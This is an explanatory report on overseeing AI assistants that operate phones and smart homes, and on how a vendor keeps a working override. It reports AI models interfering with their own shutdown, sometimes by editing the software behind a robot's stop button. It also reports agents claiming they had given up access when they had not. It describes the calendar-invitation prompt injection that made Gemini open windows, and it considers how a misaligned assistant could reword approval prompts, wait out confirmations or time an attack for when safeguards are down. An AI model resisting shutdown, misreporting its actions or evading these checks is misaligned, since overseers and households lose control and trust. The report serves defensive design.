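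ByteDance replied on 3 December that Doubao used INJECT_EVENTS only with the user's explicit consent. The company said the assistant would not make payments or prove the user's identity, and that it neither stored screen content in the cloud nor used it for training. A video on Chinese social media seemed to contradict part of this by showing a user's bank balance on other devices logged in to Doubao. The original video has since disappeared, and it could not have shown where ByteDance kept the data.

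ByteDance nonetheless stopped Doubao from operating WeChat. On 5 December it announced that it would limit the assistant's use for collecting rewards in apps, further limit its use in banking and payment apps, and suspend its use in some competitive games. It also called for clearer rules that would not deny users their legitimate right to use AI, according to China Daily (2025).

Both sides had a case. Someone who may order a meal on their own phone can reasonably ask software to order it for them. But ZTE had granted this access without the app developers' consent, which surprised Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist at SMU in Singapore. He also pointed out that agents threaten apps' advertising income by reducing the time people spend in them. A similar conflict arose in the United States in November 2025, when Amazon sued Perplexity, an American AI company, over an agent that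 shopped on Amazon for its users.

The Doubao phone assistant returned in September 2026 on a consumer phone, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, with its phone-operating feature still in beta. A new protocol called SAEP lets developers allow or refuse the assistant access to particular pages and actions in their apps, according to TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026). For the first 30 days, Doubao operated only the phone's own apps, ByteDance's apps and those whose developers had agreed. After that, it could also operate apps whose developers had not responded.

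A critical commentary, Huxiu's *豆包手机，给大家留了30天冷静期* (2026), compares this to a neighbour who walks in because nobody locked the door. It contrasts Doubao with assistants from Huawei, Apple and others, which increasingly use functions that app developers have chosen to offer. It also notes that ByteDance's cloud division helped write a Chinese standard that forbids agents from reading or operating a financial app's screen without the institution's permission.

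By mid-October, 151 apps had rejected the Doubao phone, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone*. Tencent, which owns WeChat, accounted for 65 of them. The list also included banks, rival AI assistants and apps linked to the home security brand Ezviz. Hsiao (2026), in *ByteDance's second AI-agent phone drops forced automation for permission*, concluded that the apps were mostly not yet willing to let an AI operate them.

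### Other companies as a check

The Doubao dispute shows that other companies can limit an assistant quickly. WeChat and the banks run their own servers, which neither ByteDance nor its assistant controls. They didn't need to know the assistant's aims to refuse it, so they would have been just as able to block a misaligned one.

This check has gaps. Companies protect their own customers and income, so a small developer that has never heard of SAEP leaves its app open by default. Companies can also block 30,000 experimental phones much more easily than every phone from Samsung or Apple. Blocking can be imprecise, too. In September 2026, NaviX Ultra owners reported that Tencent's game Honor of Kings had logged them out, although Doubao said it had not operated the game. The cause remains unconfirmed.

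Whether an app's refusal works also depends on how ByteDance enforces it. The consumer phone still has the INJECT_EVENTS permission, which Huxiu says apps can't resist by technical means. A misaligned assistant could ignore the list of 151 apps if the model is only instructed to leave them alone, but ignoring the list wouldn't be enough if ordinary software on the phone blocks taps in those apps.

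### Instructions in a calendar invitation

Even an assistant with carefully chosen permissions can use them on an attacker's behalf. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Gemini's web app, its phone app and a Gemini-powered version of Google Assistant. They described 14 scenarios, most of which began with a message that anyone who knew the victim's email address could send.

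In one demonstration, researchers hid an instruction in the title of a calendar invitation, which Gemini read when the user asked about the week's events. Google had tried to prevent the part of Gemini that handles the calendar from starting the part that controls the home. The researchers got around this by instructing Gemini to wait until the user said an ordinary word such as "thanks" before opening the windows. By then the instruction had reached the central model, which plans each task and is allowed to start any of the other parts, so Gemini opened the windows when the user thanked it.

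The same method switched on the boiler and the lights, deleted a calendar event, and started a Zoom call that showed the user on video. The researchers attacked only their own accounts. They used related demonstrations to argue that a few scenarios were possible, such as a worm that would spread by email.

To rate each threat, Nassi and colleagues scored its impact and its likelihood. The impact was the worst of four effects, on money, daily life, safety and privacy. The likelihood was the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score meant an easier attack. Most of the attacks needed only a laptop (3), a computing graduate's skills (2), no special timing (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day's preparation (3) and a common action by the victim (2). Their likelihood was therefore

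(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5,

and anything from 2.4 up counted as "very likely". A grid then turned likelihood and impact into a level of risk. Opening the windows came out as critical, and switching on the boiler as high. The researchers say that 73% of the threats were high to critical, though their own list gives 10 of 14, or 71%.

They then estimated the risk with a set of safeguards in place, including stricter separation between Gemini's parts and confirmation for actions that involve outside data. No threat remained above medium. But they did not repeat the attacks. They judged that an attacker would now need much better equipment, more expertise, inside knowledge and months of preparation, which lowered the likelihood to

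(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 1.17.

This is just under the 1.2 limit for "unlikely". Adding one point to any of the five scores that are below the maximum would make the attacks "moderately likely" and return the six worst threats to a high rating.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google said it had added protections before they published their work, including more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection of planted instructions. It thanked the researchers but called their techniques "theoretical", although they had filmed the attacks on a live product.

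Later work suggests that a home assistant may struggle to recognise a real command even when nobody is attacking it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PromptShield Home*, tested small open AI models on 17 video clips that included television speech, overheard conversation and genuine requests. The models should have acted in only three. They estimated that simple detectors, which react to a wake word or a pose, would have acted in all 17. Most versions acted wrongly in at most one clip, but all except one of these failed to act in any of the three clips where they should have, and every version missed a real fall.

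The test is tiny, and the best commercial models would probably do better, but it illustrates the downside of making an assistant more suspicious. A model that never acted would have been useless, even though it would have been right in 82% of the clips.

### One request to unlock a door

Suppose an assistant sends a command to unlock the front door while the whole family is out. The lock receives the same command whether a stranger planted the instruction in an email or the assistant is pursuing a goal of its own.

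| Safeguard | A stranger's email caused the command | The assistant's own aim caused it |
|---|---|---|
| A filter for planted instructions | May catch the email | Has nothing to catch |
| Separating the plan from untrusted data | Stops the email from adding a step | Fails, because the planner adds the step itself |
| A confirmation prompt | Works if the owner reads it | Works if the owner reads it and the assistant can't word or answer it |
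| A permission for one task | Works unless the task involves the door | Works unless the task involves the door or the assistant can issue permissions |
| A rule outside the model that somebody must be home | Works | Works unless the assistant can change the rule or fake the evidence |
| A cap on unlocking | Limits repeated use | Limits repeated use |

Filtering and separation protect an honest planner from text written by other people, so they fail when the assistant's own aim is the threat. Separation is still a strong defence against prompt injection. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, find that many recent designs separate an agent's "brain" from its "hands", so that other software can check a decision before it takes effect.

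One such design, CaMeL, keeps untrusted data from changing the plan and checks rules before each tool call, according to *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026). The planner in such a system could work from the owner's request alone. If the owner asked the assistant to find the plumber's email and add the visit to the calendar, the assistant could take the time from the email, but an instruction there to unlock the door couldn't change the plan.

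A misaligned planner could add the command to unlock the door even if the email contained no such instruction. Software that only tracked outsiders' text would not flag the command, because it would appear to come from a trusted source. The rules that CaMeL checks before each call could still block it, but only if they covered unlocking the door itself, not just the influence of untrusted text.

### Asking the owner

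Confirmation prompts return the decision to a person, but people who see too many of them may stop reading them. Wang Yuan, a data law scholar whom Sacks cites, warns that pop-up boxes become ineffective when there are too many.

An overcautious assistant could easily cause such a flood. One model in Zhang's test asked the user in 82% to 100% of the clips, depending on how much information it received. At 82%, a household that made 30 requests a day would see about 25 prompts. The model also changed its decision in 16 of the 17 clips when the researchers ran the test repeatedly, so its questions were not a sign of careful judgement. Users are more likely to pay attention to prompts if the assistant can turn on a lamp without asking but must always ask about the door.

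If a misaligned assistant wrote the approval prompt, it could ask "Accept the parcel?" when the command would unlock the door. Ordinary software should therefore write the prompt from the command. On a phone where the assistant has the INJECT_EVENTS permission, it might be able to tap "Approve" itself, so the owner should have to approve with a fingerprint or a button on the lock.

Even if the owner has to approve its requests, the assistant could ask when the owner is busy. If the owner caught nine out of ten improper requests, an assistant that tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of getting at least one through. But each refusal would give the owner a reason to be suspicious.

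Nassi and colleagues suggest that the assistant show a countdown with a cancel button before it acts. This would interrupt people less than asking for confirmation, but it wouldn't help if nobody was looking at the screen, for example because the family was out. The researchers recommend it only as a last resort, because it relies on the user to stop the attack.

### Narrow permissions and caps

An assistant that only has to turn on the lights doesn't need access to the lock. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, applied this idea to AI agents in Home Assistant, a free program for running a smart home. They gave each agent a short list of tools and a temporary token that an authorised user could revoke. They gave the agents no access to the operating system and included no critical devices in the home.

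When the researchers asked for information from a forbidden part of the system, the agent tried to get it with the tools it had, and failed. This was a brief trial rather than a security test, but it shows why a short tool list is useful against a misaligned planner, since the limit did not depend on the agent's motives.

However, the agents in this trial could also write automations, which could keep running after an agent's token expired. For example, an agent with temporary access to a lock could write a rule to open it every Friday. Whoever revokes an agent's access should therefore also review the automations it created.

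A task may also require a dangerous permission. An assistant that has to let a plumber in at three needs permission to unlock the door then, and it could use that permission to let in someone else.

Caps on an assistant's actions limit the damage when other safeguards fail. Nassi and colleagues propose that an assistant should need the user's approval for every tool after the first in a single turn. They also suggest a button to undo what the assistant has just done. An undo button would work well for a light or a thermostat, but actions with irreversible consequences need a limit set in advance, such as unlocking the door only once per visitor.

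A lock's maker could enforce such a cap on its own servers, so the cap would hold whatever the assistant's aims. But a patient assistant could stay below it, and a cap for one home doesn't limit the total across all homes. If assistants unlocked the door twice a day in each of ten million homes, the daily total would be 20 million. Another 100,000 would add only 0.5%, probably too little to exceed a daily cap for the whole service. The same 100,000 would stand out between two and four in the morning, so the maker should set a separate service-wide cap for each hour.

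### A rule outside the model

Zhan and colleagues tested whether AI models could guard a door. An AI agent that controlled the lock received requests from another agent to open the front door, some with a claim that the requesting agent had permission. The researchers used four families of open models in six configurations and compared several ways of deciding whether to unlock the door.

The full policy had seven conditions. Four concerned a "lease", a temporary permission that had to come from the home's main agent, name the agent making the request, cover the right door and match the current state of the home. Two more required evidence no more than 30 seconds old, from a phone, camera or button, that a resident was present. Finally, the home could not be in vacation or lockdown mode.

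| What decides whether to unlock | Unlocked when it should have refused | Refused when it should have unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| The model, with no rule | 87% | 1% |
| The model, told to confirm that the resident is home | 91% | 4% |
| The model, with the full policy in writing | 25% | 17% |
| A separate AI model that checks the policy | 18% | 9% |
| An ordinary program that checks the policy | 0% | 0% |

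With the full policy in writing, the models wrongly unlocked the door 183 times, and in 177 of those cases they had already looked up the facts that should have stopped them. They were especially likely to accept near misses, such as a reading one or two seconds too old. With no rule, one model unlocked the door in two of 60 cases after a plain request, but in 53 of 60 when the other agent claimed, without support, to have permission.

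A decision counted as correct if it matched the same policy that the program checks, so the program's perfect score shows that it applied the policy exactly, not that the policy was good. The models were compressed to run on local hardware, and the experiment did not involve a real lock. Larger commercial models might make fewer mistakes, but accuracy alone wouldn't solve misalignment, since a model can understand a rule perfectly and still deliberately break it.

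The program, by contrast, checks only who sent the request, the requested action and the recorded state of the home. It never reads the requesting agent's message, so a clever argument has no effect on it. It takes about a millisecond, while the models took between 0.4 and 5.4 seconds.

AI can still help write such a rule in advance. The same models translated five written policies into rules for the program, and 28 of the 30 results passed an automatic check on the first attempt. The other two passed after one correction. When the researchers asked the models to loosen a finished rule for convenience, the models complied all 12 times, but another program rejected every change because it accepted automatic changes only if they made a rule stricter.

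A misaligned model might make a rule unsafe in its first version. The automatic check requires the four conditions about the lease, but apparently not the two about a resident's presence. When the researchers removed those two conditions in a test, the program accepted all 24 requests that lacked recent evidence that someone was home. A person should therefore read each new rule before it takes effect, which is realistic when the rule has only seven lines.

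The design also depends on who issues the leases. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised main agent could issue a valid lease for an unsafe command. A household might well make its general assistant the main agent, because the family talks to it. If that assistant were misaligned, it could give itself permission and meet all four lease conditions.

The presence conditions would still keep the door locked at two in the afternoon, with the family out, but might not at three in the morning, because a phone by the bed could count as evidence that somebody was home. One of the researchers' stricter rules accepts only a button press within the last 15 seconds. A model in a data centre can't meet that condition unless it fakes the signal or persuades someone to press the button. Under this rule, the family could no longer open the door by voice from the sofa, but could still control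 the lights by voice.

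## How a vendor can keep a working override

Permissions limit an assistant that everybody wants to keep running. If a vendor discovers that its assistant is misusing them, it needs an override, a means by which the vendor, or another authorised party, can stop or constrain the assistant on devices already sold. A working override passes five tests:

1. It reaches enough of the devices.
2. It acts fast enough to prevent most of the harm.
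3. It does not depend on the assistant, either to carry out the stop or to confirm it.
4. It leaves every device in a safe state, meaning the condition that kind of device should enter when it stops.
5. Only people entitled to use it can use it.

How many devices an override must reach, and how quickly, depends on the harm. If an assistant nudges customers toward overpriced groceries, a vendor that stops it in 95% of homes within a few days will prevent most of the loss. If the assistant is unlocking doors, a few days is far too long. Even a ten-minute delay could matter, because a service that handles 100 million requests a day handles nearly 700,000 in that time.

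Improving an override on one test can make it worse on another. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt dangerous machines, gives the example of escalators in Washington. The transit authority kept quiet about the escalators' emergency buttons because it feared pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider.

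### The shutdown of the Galaxy Note 7

Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 shows how hard it can be to stop a product that does nothing to resist. The phone went on sale in August 2016, and some batteries soon began to smoke and catch fire. Samsung announced a recall of 2.5 million phones on 2 September. *Verizon Now Also Decides To Kill Remaining Note 7 Phones* (Pressman, 2016) reports that some of the replacements had battery problems too, and that Samsung abandoned the product on 11 October.

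Samsung's first software measure was a mild one, an update prepared in September that stopped the Note7's battery charging beyond 60% (Weiss, 2016, *Samsung to Limit Note7 Battery Charges to 60% as Recall Continues*). Samsung later set a limit of 30% in Europe.

By 9 December, American owners had returned more than 93% of the recalled phones, according to Samsung. The company announced that, starting on 19 December, an update would stop the rest from charging or working as mobile phones. Based on the million phones in the first official American recall, up to about 70,000 had not been returned. The true number may have been higher, because Samsung had also withdrawn the replacements.

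Samsung needed the mobile carriers to send out the update. AT&T, Sprint and T-Mobile agreed, but Verizon, the largest, refused because the update could leave customers with no way to call for help. Verizon changed its mind on 15 December without explaining why, but held the update back until 5 January so that customers could reach relatives and emergency services during the holidays (Verizon, 2016). Popular Science gives the dates as 27 December for T-Mobile, 5 January for AT&T and Verizon, and 8 January for Sprint. Sprint's date was 30 days after Samsung's announcement and 128 days after the first recall.

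On 17 January, Pressman (2017) reported in *Thousands of Verizon Customers Won’t Turn in Samsung Galaxy Note 7 Phones* that thousands of Verizon's customers had still somehow avoided the update. Verizon responded by connecting all their outgoing calls, except 911 emergency calls, to customer service.

The shutdown had good reach but was too slow. Whether it left the phones in a safe state depends on which danger is considered. A phone that can't charge is much less likely to start a fire, but it is useless to someone who needs to call an ambulance. Both dangers were real, and Samsung gave more weight to the fire risk while Verizon gave more to the loss of emergency calls.

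Verizon's power to refuse was also a protection. If a thief or a misaligned assistant had gained control of Samsung's updates and ordered the same shutdown, a carrier that questioned the order might have stopped it. A vendor that removed a carrier's power to refuse in order to avoid delays would lose that protection too. It could instead agree with its partners that it may impose a mild, reversible limit, such as a charging cap, immediately and on its own, but needs a second company's consent for a permanent shutdown.

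Unlike Samsung's update, Verizon's redirection of calls worked in the carrier's network, so it didn't depend on the phone accepting new software. The owner could still call 911, but the redirection did nothing about the battery.

Samsung also had to consider how customers would react. SamMobile cited one report that more than 140,000 phones were still in use in South Korea, and another that Samsung might withhold the disabling update there for fear of a backlash. Samsung then said it would limit charging in South Korea as well. The maker of a companion robot could face stronger protests, because owners may be attached to the robot.

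### Whether AI models resist a shutdown

Unlike the Note 7, an AI assistant might resist an update meant to disable it. In tests, some AI models have interfered with their own shutdown, and in one case the model controlled a robot.

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a language model controlling a robot dog as it patrolled a room that contained a red button for shutting the dog down. When the model saw someone press the button, it sometimes prevented the shutdown, for example by changing the software involved. This happened in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. With only ten physical trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made the behaviour less common in simulation but didn't end it.

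*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) tested 13 models, without robots, in more than 100,000 trials. Each model worked on a simple task that a shutdown mechanism would interrupt. Some models interfered with the mechanism up to 97% of the time, despite an explicit instruction not to. The models were less likely to obey that instruction in the system prompt, which holds a vendor's standing instructions, than in the user's message. This is awkward for the vendor of a home assistant, which would normally put such a rule in the system prompt.

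Thorstad (2026) is more sceptical in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. He notes that without an instruction to comply, three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the user's message included one, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The strongest wording reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. Thorstad argues that the problem lies largely with one model out of 13, on one task where resisting did no significant harm.

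In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind looked for the cause in a similar test. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems and learned partway through that requesting the next one would shut it down. The researchers varied the instructions and ran each version about 1,000 times.

| What the instructions said about shutdown | How often the model complied at once |
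|---|---|
| Nothing in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown might come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Shutdown had priority over the maths, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model would replace this one | 100% |

The 7% figure makes the model look worse than it was, because the researchers counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even looking at a file. When the model didn't comply, its written reasoning showed that it was trying to finish the maths or save its answers. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini complied every time too. All three models complied when the shutdown came after they had finished the task.

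Google DeepMind concluded that conflicting instructions explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive. It called this "accident risk", rather than a model pursuing its own agenda. It did not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation or claim that its wording would work in other situations.

In the discussion below the post, one critic replied that instrumental convergence predicts that a model will prevent a shutdown in order to finish a task. On this view, clear instructions outweighed that reasoning but didn't remove it. Another participant answered that a model can try to finish its current task without having a general tendency to preserve itself. The disagreement matters most in situations that no instruction covers, and this test didn't include any.

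Even with perfect compliance in 1,000 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, which would be 30,000 devices in a fleet of ten million.

Evidence from late 2026 is mixed. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates self-preservation "weakly plausible". The two studies it relies on put models in acute crises, so role-playing or simple problem-solving could explain what the models did.

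*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer and broader benchmark, tested 15 models in 142 scenarios in which a simulated person gives an AI agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept a shutdown or hand its work to a replacement. It counted any attempt to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome as self-preservation, whatever the motive. Models did this in 26.4% of episodes, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of the self-preservation episodes, what the person needed never happened.

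Self-preservation was most common, at 69%, when the decision was about giving up access or computing power. In 43% of self-preservation cases, the agent appeared to comply in conversation, but its action log showed that it had never taken the step it promised or claimed. These were simulations, but they suggest that a vendor should not rely on an assistant's word that it will give up its access or has done so.

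A vendor can keep a working override by using a stop control that the model can't edit. This helps whether the model blocks a shutdown to preserve itself or to finish cleaning the floor, since the robot keeps moving in both cases. In Palisade's test, the button worked through software that the model could change. If the button had cut the power to the motors directly, those changes would not have kept the robot moving.

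Perez reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that a model treats even the firmest instruction as one more thing to weigh. But its output does nothing until ordinary software carries it out, so people can stop an agent by closing its account or cutting its connection, whatever the model writes.

### When two safeguards fail together

A vendor may want a second safeguard in case the first one fails. Suppose a server can cut off the assistant's access, a separate program can stop the device, and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time.

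Now suppose that half of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as an expired certificate or a fault in one data centre. That cause alone occurs 0.5% of the time. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If *p* is the chance that each safeguard fails and *s* is the share of failures with a common cause, the chance that both fail is

*P* = *s* × *p* + ((1 − *s*) × *p*)².

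The table uses a *p* of 1% and shows how many devices out of ten million would, on average, keep running after the vendor tried to stop them.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both safeguards fail | Devices still running |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 0.02% | 2,000 |
| 10% | 0.11% | 11,000 |
| 50% | 0.50% | 50,000 |
| All | 1% | 100,000 |

If one failure in a hundred has a common cause, the risk of both safeguards failing together roughly doubles. If half of failures do, adding a third safeguard that the same cause could disable would hardly help, because that cause would still disable all three 0.5% of the time. These averages also don't show when the failures would occur. A broken data centre might leave every device running on one day and none on any other.

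These calculations assume that failures happen by chance, which is too optimistic when the assistant is the threat. Two independent safeguards that are each out of action 1% of the time are both out of action for about 53 minutes a year. If half their failures are shared, this rises to about 44 hours. An accidental fault would be unlikely to occur during that time, but a misaligned assistant that could see the state of both safeguards could wait for it. The assistant might also cause the safeguards to fail.

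People have already attacked a safeguard in this way. Perez recounts that malicious software called Triton, found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, was built to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. Investigators discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

Vendors can reduce the overlap between two safeguards by running them on different computers, with different staff and different keys. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes robots in which one language model plans and others check the plan for danger, and it says this reduces correlated errors. But copies of one model would share any hidden fault, so an ordinary program or a physical switch would be a better second safeguard.

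### What a device should do when it stops

Cutting the power is safe for some devices and dangerous for others. The table lists a suggested safe state for each of six common devices.

| Device | Possible safe state | Danger of a careless stop |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Assistant off, with alarms and a basic way to call for help still working | Someone who has fallen can't call for help |
| Phone | Assistant off, with calls and messages still working | The owner can't reach an ambulance |
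| Door lock | Locked from outside but easy to open by hand from inside | People can't escape a fire, or the door stays open |
| Heater | A fixed, moderate temperature | Frozen pipes or an ill resident |
| Robot vacuum | Stationary, with its wheels off | Somebody trips over it |
| Walking robot | Sitting or lying down with empty hands, then motors off | It falls on a child or drops a hot pan |

Factories have long dealt with the walking robot's problem. A machinery standard that Perez cites distinguishes between cutting a machine's power immediately and bringing it to a controlled stop first. A humanoid usually needs the controlled stop, because its motors keep it upright. But if the assistant can change the software that performs the controlled stop, it could interfere with the stop. A separate small computer could lower the robot and then cut the power after, say, ten seconds, whether or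 not the robot had finished sitting down.

In *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for protecting robots that language models control, the robot refuses ordinary actions if a check fails, for example because a signature is invalid. It can still perform a few pre-approved emergency actions, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position or asking a person for help. *AuthGuard-R* also warns against letting the robot carry out the model's raw commands if the checking program crashes.

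A robot can respond safely to missing information by not moving. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers disconnected a Unitree G1 humanoid's camera during an interaction, and the robot withheld movement instead of relying on an old picture of the room. They ran this test only once, so it shows that the response is possible but gives little evidence of how reliable the robot is.

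A vendor should block new commands from the assistant immediately but stop powerful appliances in batches over several minutes, because stopping them all together could destabilise the grid. If a vendor switched off a million 2 kW heaters at once and half of them were running, electricity demand would fall by 1 GW. A change of about that size triggered load shedding in the simulations of Britain's grid, although a fall in demand pushes the frequency up instead of down.

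### Four ways to build an override

The table compares four designs. The speeds are rough estimates for a vendor that has prepared well.

| Design | What it reaches | Speed | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking the assistant's credentials | Every connected device that checks them | Seconds to minutes | The assistant can obtain new credentials or has left automations running |
| A hardware cut-off | One device | Immediate | Nobody nearby is willing to use it |
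| A separate recovery image | Each device that restarts from it | Hours to weeks | The main software can alter the image |
| Local control | One home | Immediate | The assistant also runs the local controls |

Revoking the assistant's credentials is the best first step for most home devices, because it cuts off the assistant and keeps the device's basic functions. For example, once a lock's maker stops accepting the assistant's access tokens, the assistant can no longer unlock the door, but the family can still use a key or the maker's app, and the lock needs no new software.

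An assistant may have passed its access on to other AI agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a form of revocation that cancels every credential derived from the original, including those held by the agent's helpers, without the agent's cooperation. The vendor must also prevent the agent from logging in again. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes ending an agent's current session from permanently deleting its identity. An agent that has lost only its session may still have a registration that other systems trust.

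Revocation can't undo what the assistant has already done. Perez lists six places where people can halt an AI agent, from the model to the power supply, and finds that none is enough alone. If a vendor stops the model, other software may still carry out commands the model has already sent. If the vendor blocks one tool, the agent may find another route. The vendor should also suspend any automations the assistant wrote until somebody has reviewed them, because they could otherwise keep running.

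The ability to revoke access selectively also helps. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and Fable 5 didn't return worldwide until 1 July. The withdrawal shows that a model maker can stop a model everywhere, but with heavy disruption for users who weren't the target, which could make a company hesitate. A vendor that could remove only the assistant's access to locks, or remove access in only one country, might act sooner and on weaker evidence.

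The vendor has to notice the problem first. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes NVIDIA Sentry, a design for data centres that monitors AI agents from a separate system that the agents' own computer doesn't control. NVIDIA says Sentry can isolate an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundaries. That would be fast enough for almost any household device, but only for misconduct that the monitor detects, and an assistant that orders bad repairs stays within its boundaries.

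Hardware cut-offs take longer to roll out but are harder to defeat. The microphone button on an Echo speaker cuts the power to the microphones, so a change to the assistant's instructions can't turn them back on. A similar switch could disconnect a robot's motors once it has reached a safe position. An owner who notices something wrong can use such switches without knowing the cause, involving the vendor or having an internet connection.

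Physical cut-offs depend on the owner, because the vendor can't press a button on ten million devices, and an owner who is attached to the device may not want to use the cut-off. A microphone cut-off also prevents someone from calling for help by voice, so a speaker for an older person might need a separate emergency button. For a lock, a mechanical key is usually better than a power cut-off.

A recovery image is a second, very simple copy of a device's software, kept for repairs. Vendors need one because a compromised device may block ordinary updates. IEEE RAS quotes Andreas Makris, who helped find the 2025 Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's robots, as saying that an attacker could plant software in a robot's startup routine and stop it from installing new firmware without the owner knowing. An assistant with update-level access could do the same.

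A recovery image should sit in storage that the main software can't change. The owner could start it by holding down a physical button. It would contact the vendor, download clean software and install it only if a separate recovery key had signed it. The people who guard that key should not be the ones who sign normal updates, and the vendor could require several of them to sign. A thief or an AI agent that had captured the key for normal updates still couldn't block the repair.

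As the recovery image ages, attackers may learn to exploit flaws in it, so vendors should keep it small and let it do almost nothing except install signed software. Recovery also requires someone to hold down the button, unless a hardware timer restarts the device.

Local control lets a household operate its devices without the vendor's servers. It can range from a wall switch to a home computer that runs all the automations. If those servers are compromised, the household can disconnect from the internet and still have heating.

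Local control has a disadvantage when the AI runs locally too. The researchers who disconnected the G1's camera had also put its speech recognition and language model on local computers, with no model in the cloud, so a vendor could not have stopped the robot by switching off a server. Local control is therefore most useful as an override when a person or a simple program has it and the assistant runs elsewhere.

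### Practising the shutdown

People may not use an override even when it works. Perez describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, when an escalator trapped a man by his clothing. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. In July the same escalator trapped another person, and somebody stopped it within about two minutes. The campaign may have helped, though news of the death could also explain the faster response.

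Professionals also hesitate. Pilots are supposed to climb away from an unstable landing approach and try again, but they do so only about 3% of the time. A vendor's engineers might be just as reluctant to turn off a popular assistant at midnight over an ambiguous warning.

Rehearsals can make the decision easier. A vendor could ask customers to volunteer, then switch off the assistant for five minutes on 10,000 of their devices, chosen at random. If the assistant kept running on 100 of them, the vendor should expect roughly 100,000 failures in a fleet of ten million, assuming the volunteers' devices are typical. The vendor should count failures from records that the assistant can't alter. It should also check how the shutdown affected people at home, since an engineer may not know that a customer uses the speaker to call a carer.

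Vendors also need their partners to cooperate with an override. Carriers had to decide whether to help Samsung shut down the Note 7 when phones were already catching fire. If Samsung and Verizon had agreed beforehand on what would justify a shutdown and how customers would make emergency calls, they might have saved weeks. Perez describes a voluntary group that companies formed to contain Conficker, a computer worm that began to spread in November 2008. One participant said the group couldn't force members to act because they would have quit.

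A rehearsal should include restarting the assistant, because a vendor that doesn't know how to restart it safely may be slow to stop it. Anthropic restored access to its models in stages, after training a filter to block the safeguard bypass that had worried the government. A vendor could likewise restore a home assistant's control of lights and timers first, and of locks and payments later.

Frequent rehearsals would give a misaligned assistant more chances to learn how the override works. A vendor would do better to design an override that still works when the assistant understands it than to avoid testing.

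### When someone steals the override

A way to control every device remotely is valuable to criminals, spies and a misaligned assistant. For example, the Unitree Go1, a consumer robot dog, contained a remote-access service that started automatically and that Unitree had not disclosed to owners. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), an official record of the flaw, reports that the manufacturer, or anyone with the right key, could take complete control of the robot. An intruder could also use the robot to reach other devices on the owner's network.

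The researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found the service while examining their own robots. According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, anyone who found the service's public interface could use it without logging in to see where the robots were and watch live video from those that were online. They could also take full control of a robot if its owner hadn't changed the default password. Robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon may have been exposed at some point.

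Makris could not say whether Unitree had meant to enable surveillance or had just programmed the robot badly. Unitree said that hackers had illegally obtained a management key for another company's service, that it had shut the service down, and that its newer robots were unaffected. It also said such services were common in robots. The researchers first told Unitree of their suspicions in December 2023, but Unitree did not disable the key until March 2025, two days after they made their findings public. AHA! advises owners to remove the service as well, because Unitree could create another key.

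The Go1's service fails the fifth test badly, but it also gave far more access than an override needs. Stopping a robot doesn't require live video, the ability to drive it or access to the home network. A vendor could build a narrower control whose key can sign only orders to enter the safe state. A thief with that key could annoy many people, and might demand money to stop, but couldn't use the robots to spy on them.

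Even a command that can only stop devices needs protection. Perez cites an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Software outside the agent should check who sent a stop command and whether that person is authorized to give it. The vendor could let one employee order a short pause, require several signatures for a longer one, and tell owners each time. These measures would also make it harder for a misaligned assistant to erode people's trust in the override by triggering false alarms.

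### Offline devices and closed vendors

A device that is offline can't receive an order to stop. This hardly matters for a speaker that loses access to its model when it loses its connection, but it matters a great deal for a robot with a capable model on board, or for one whose software someone has altered to ignore the vendor.

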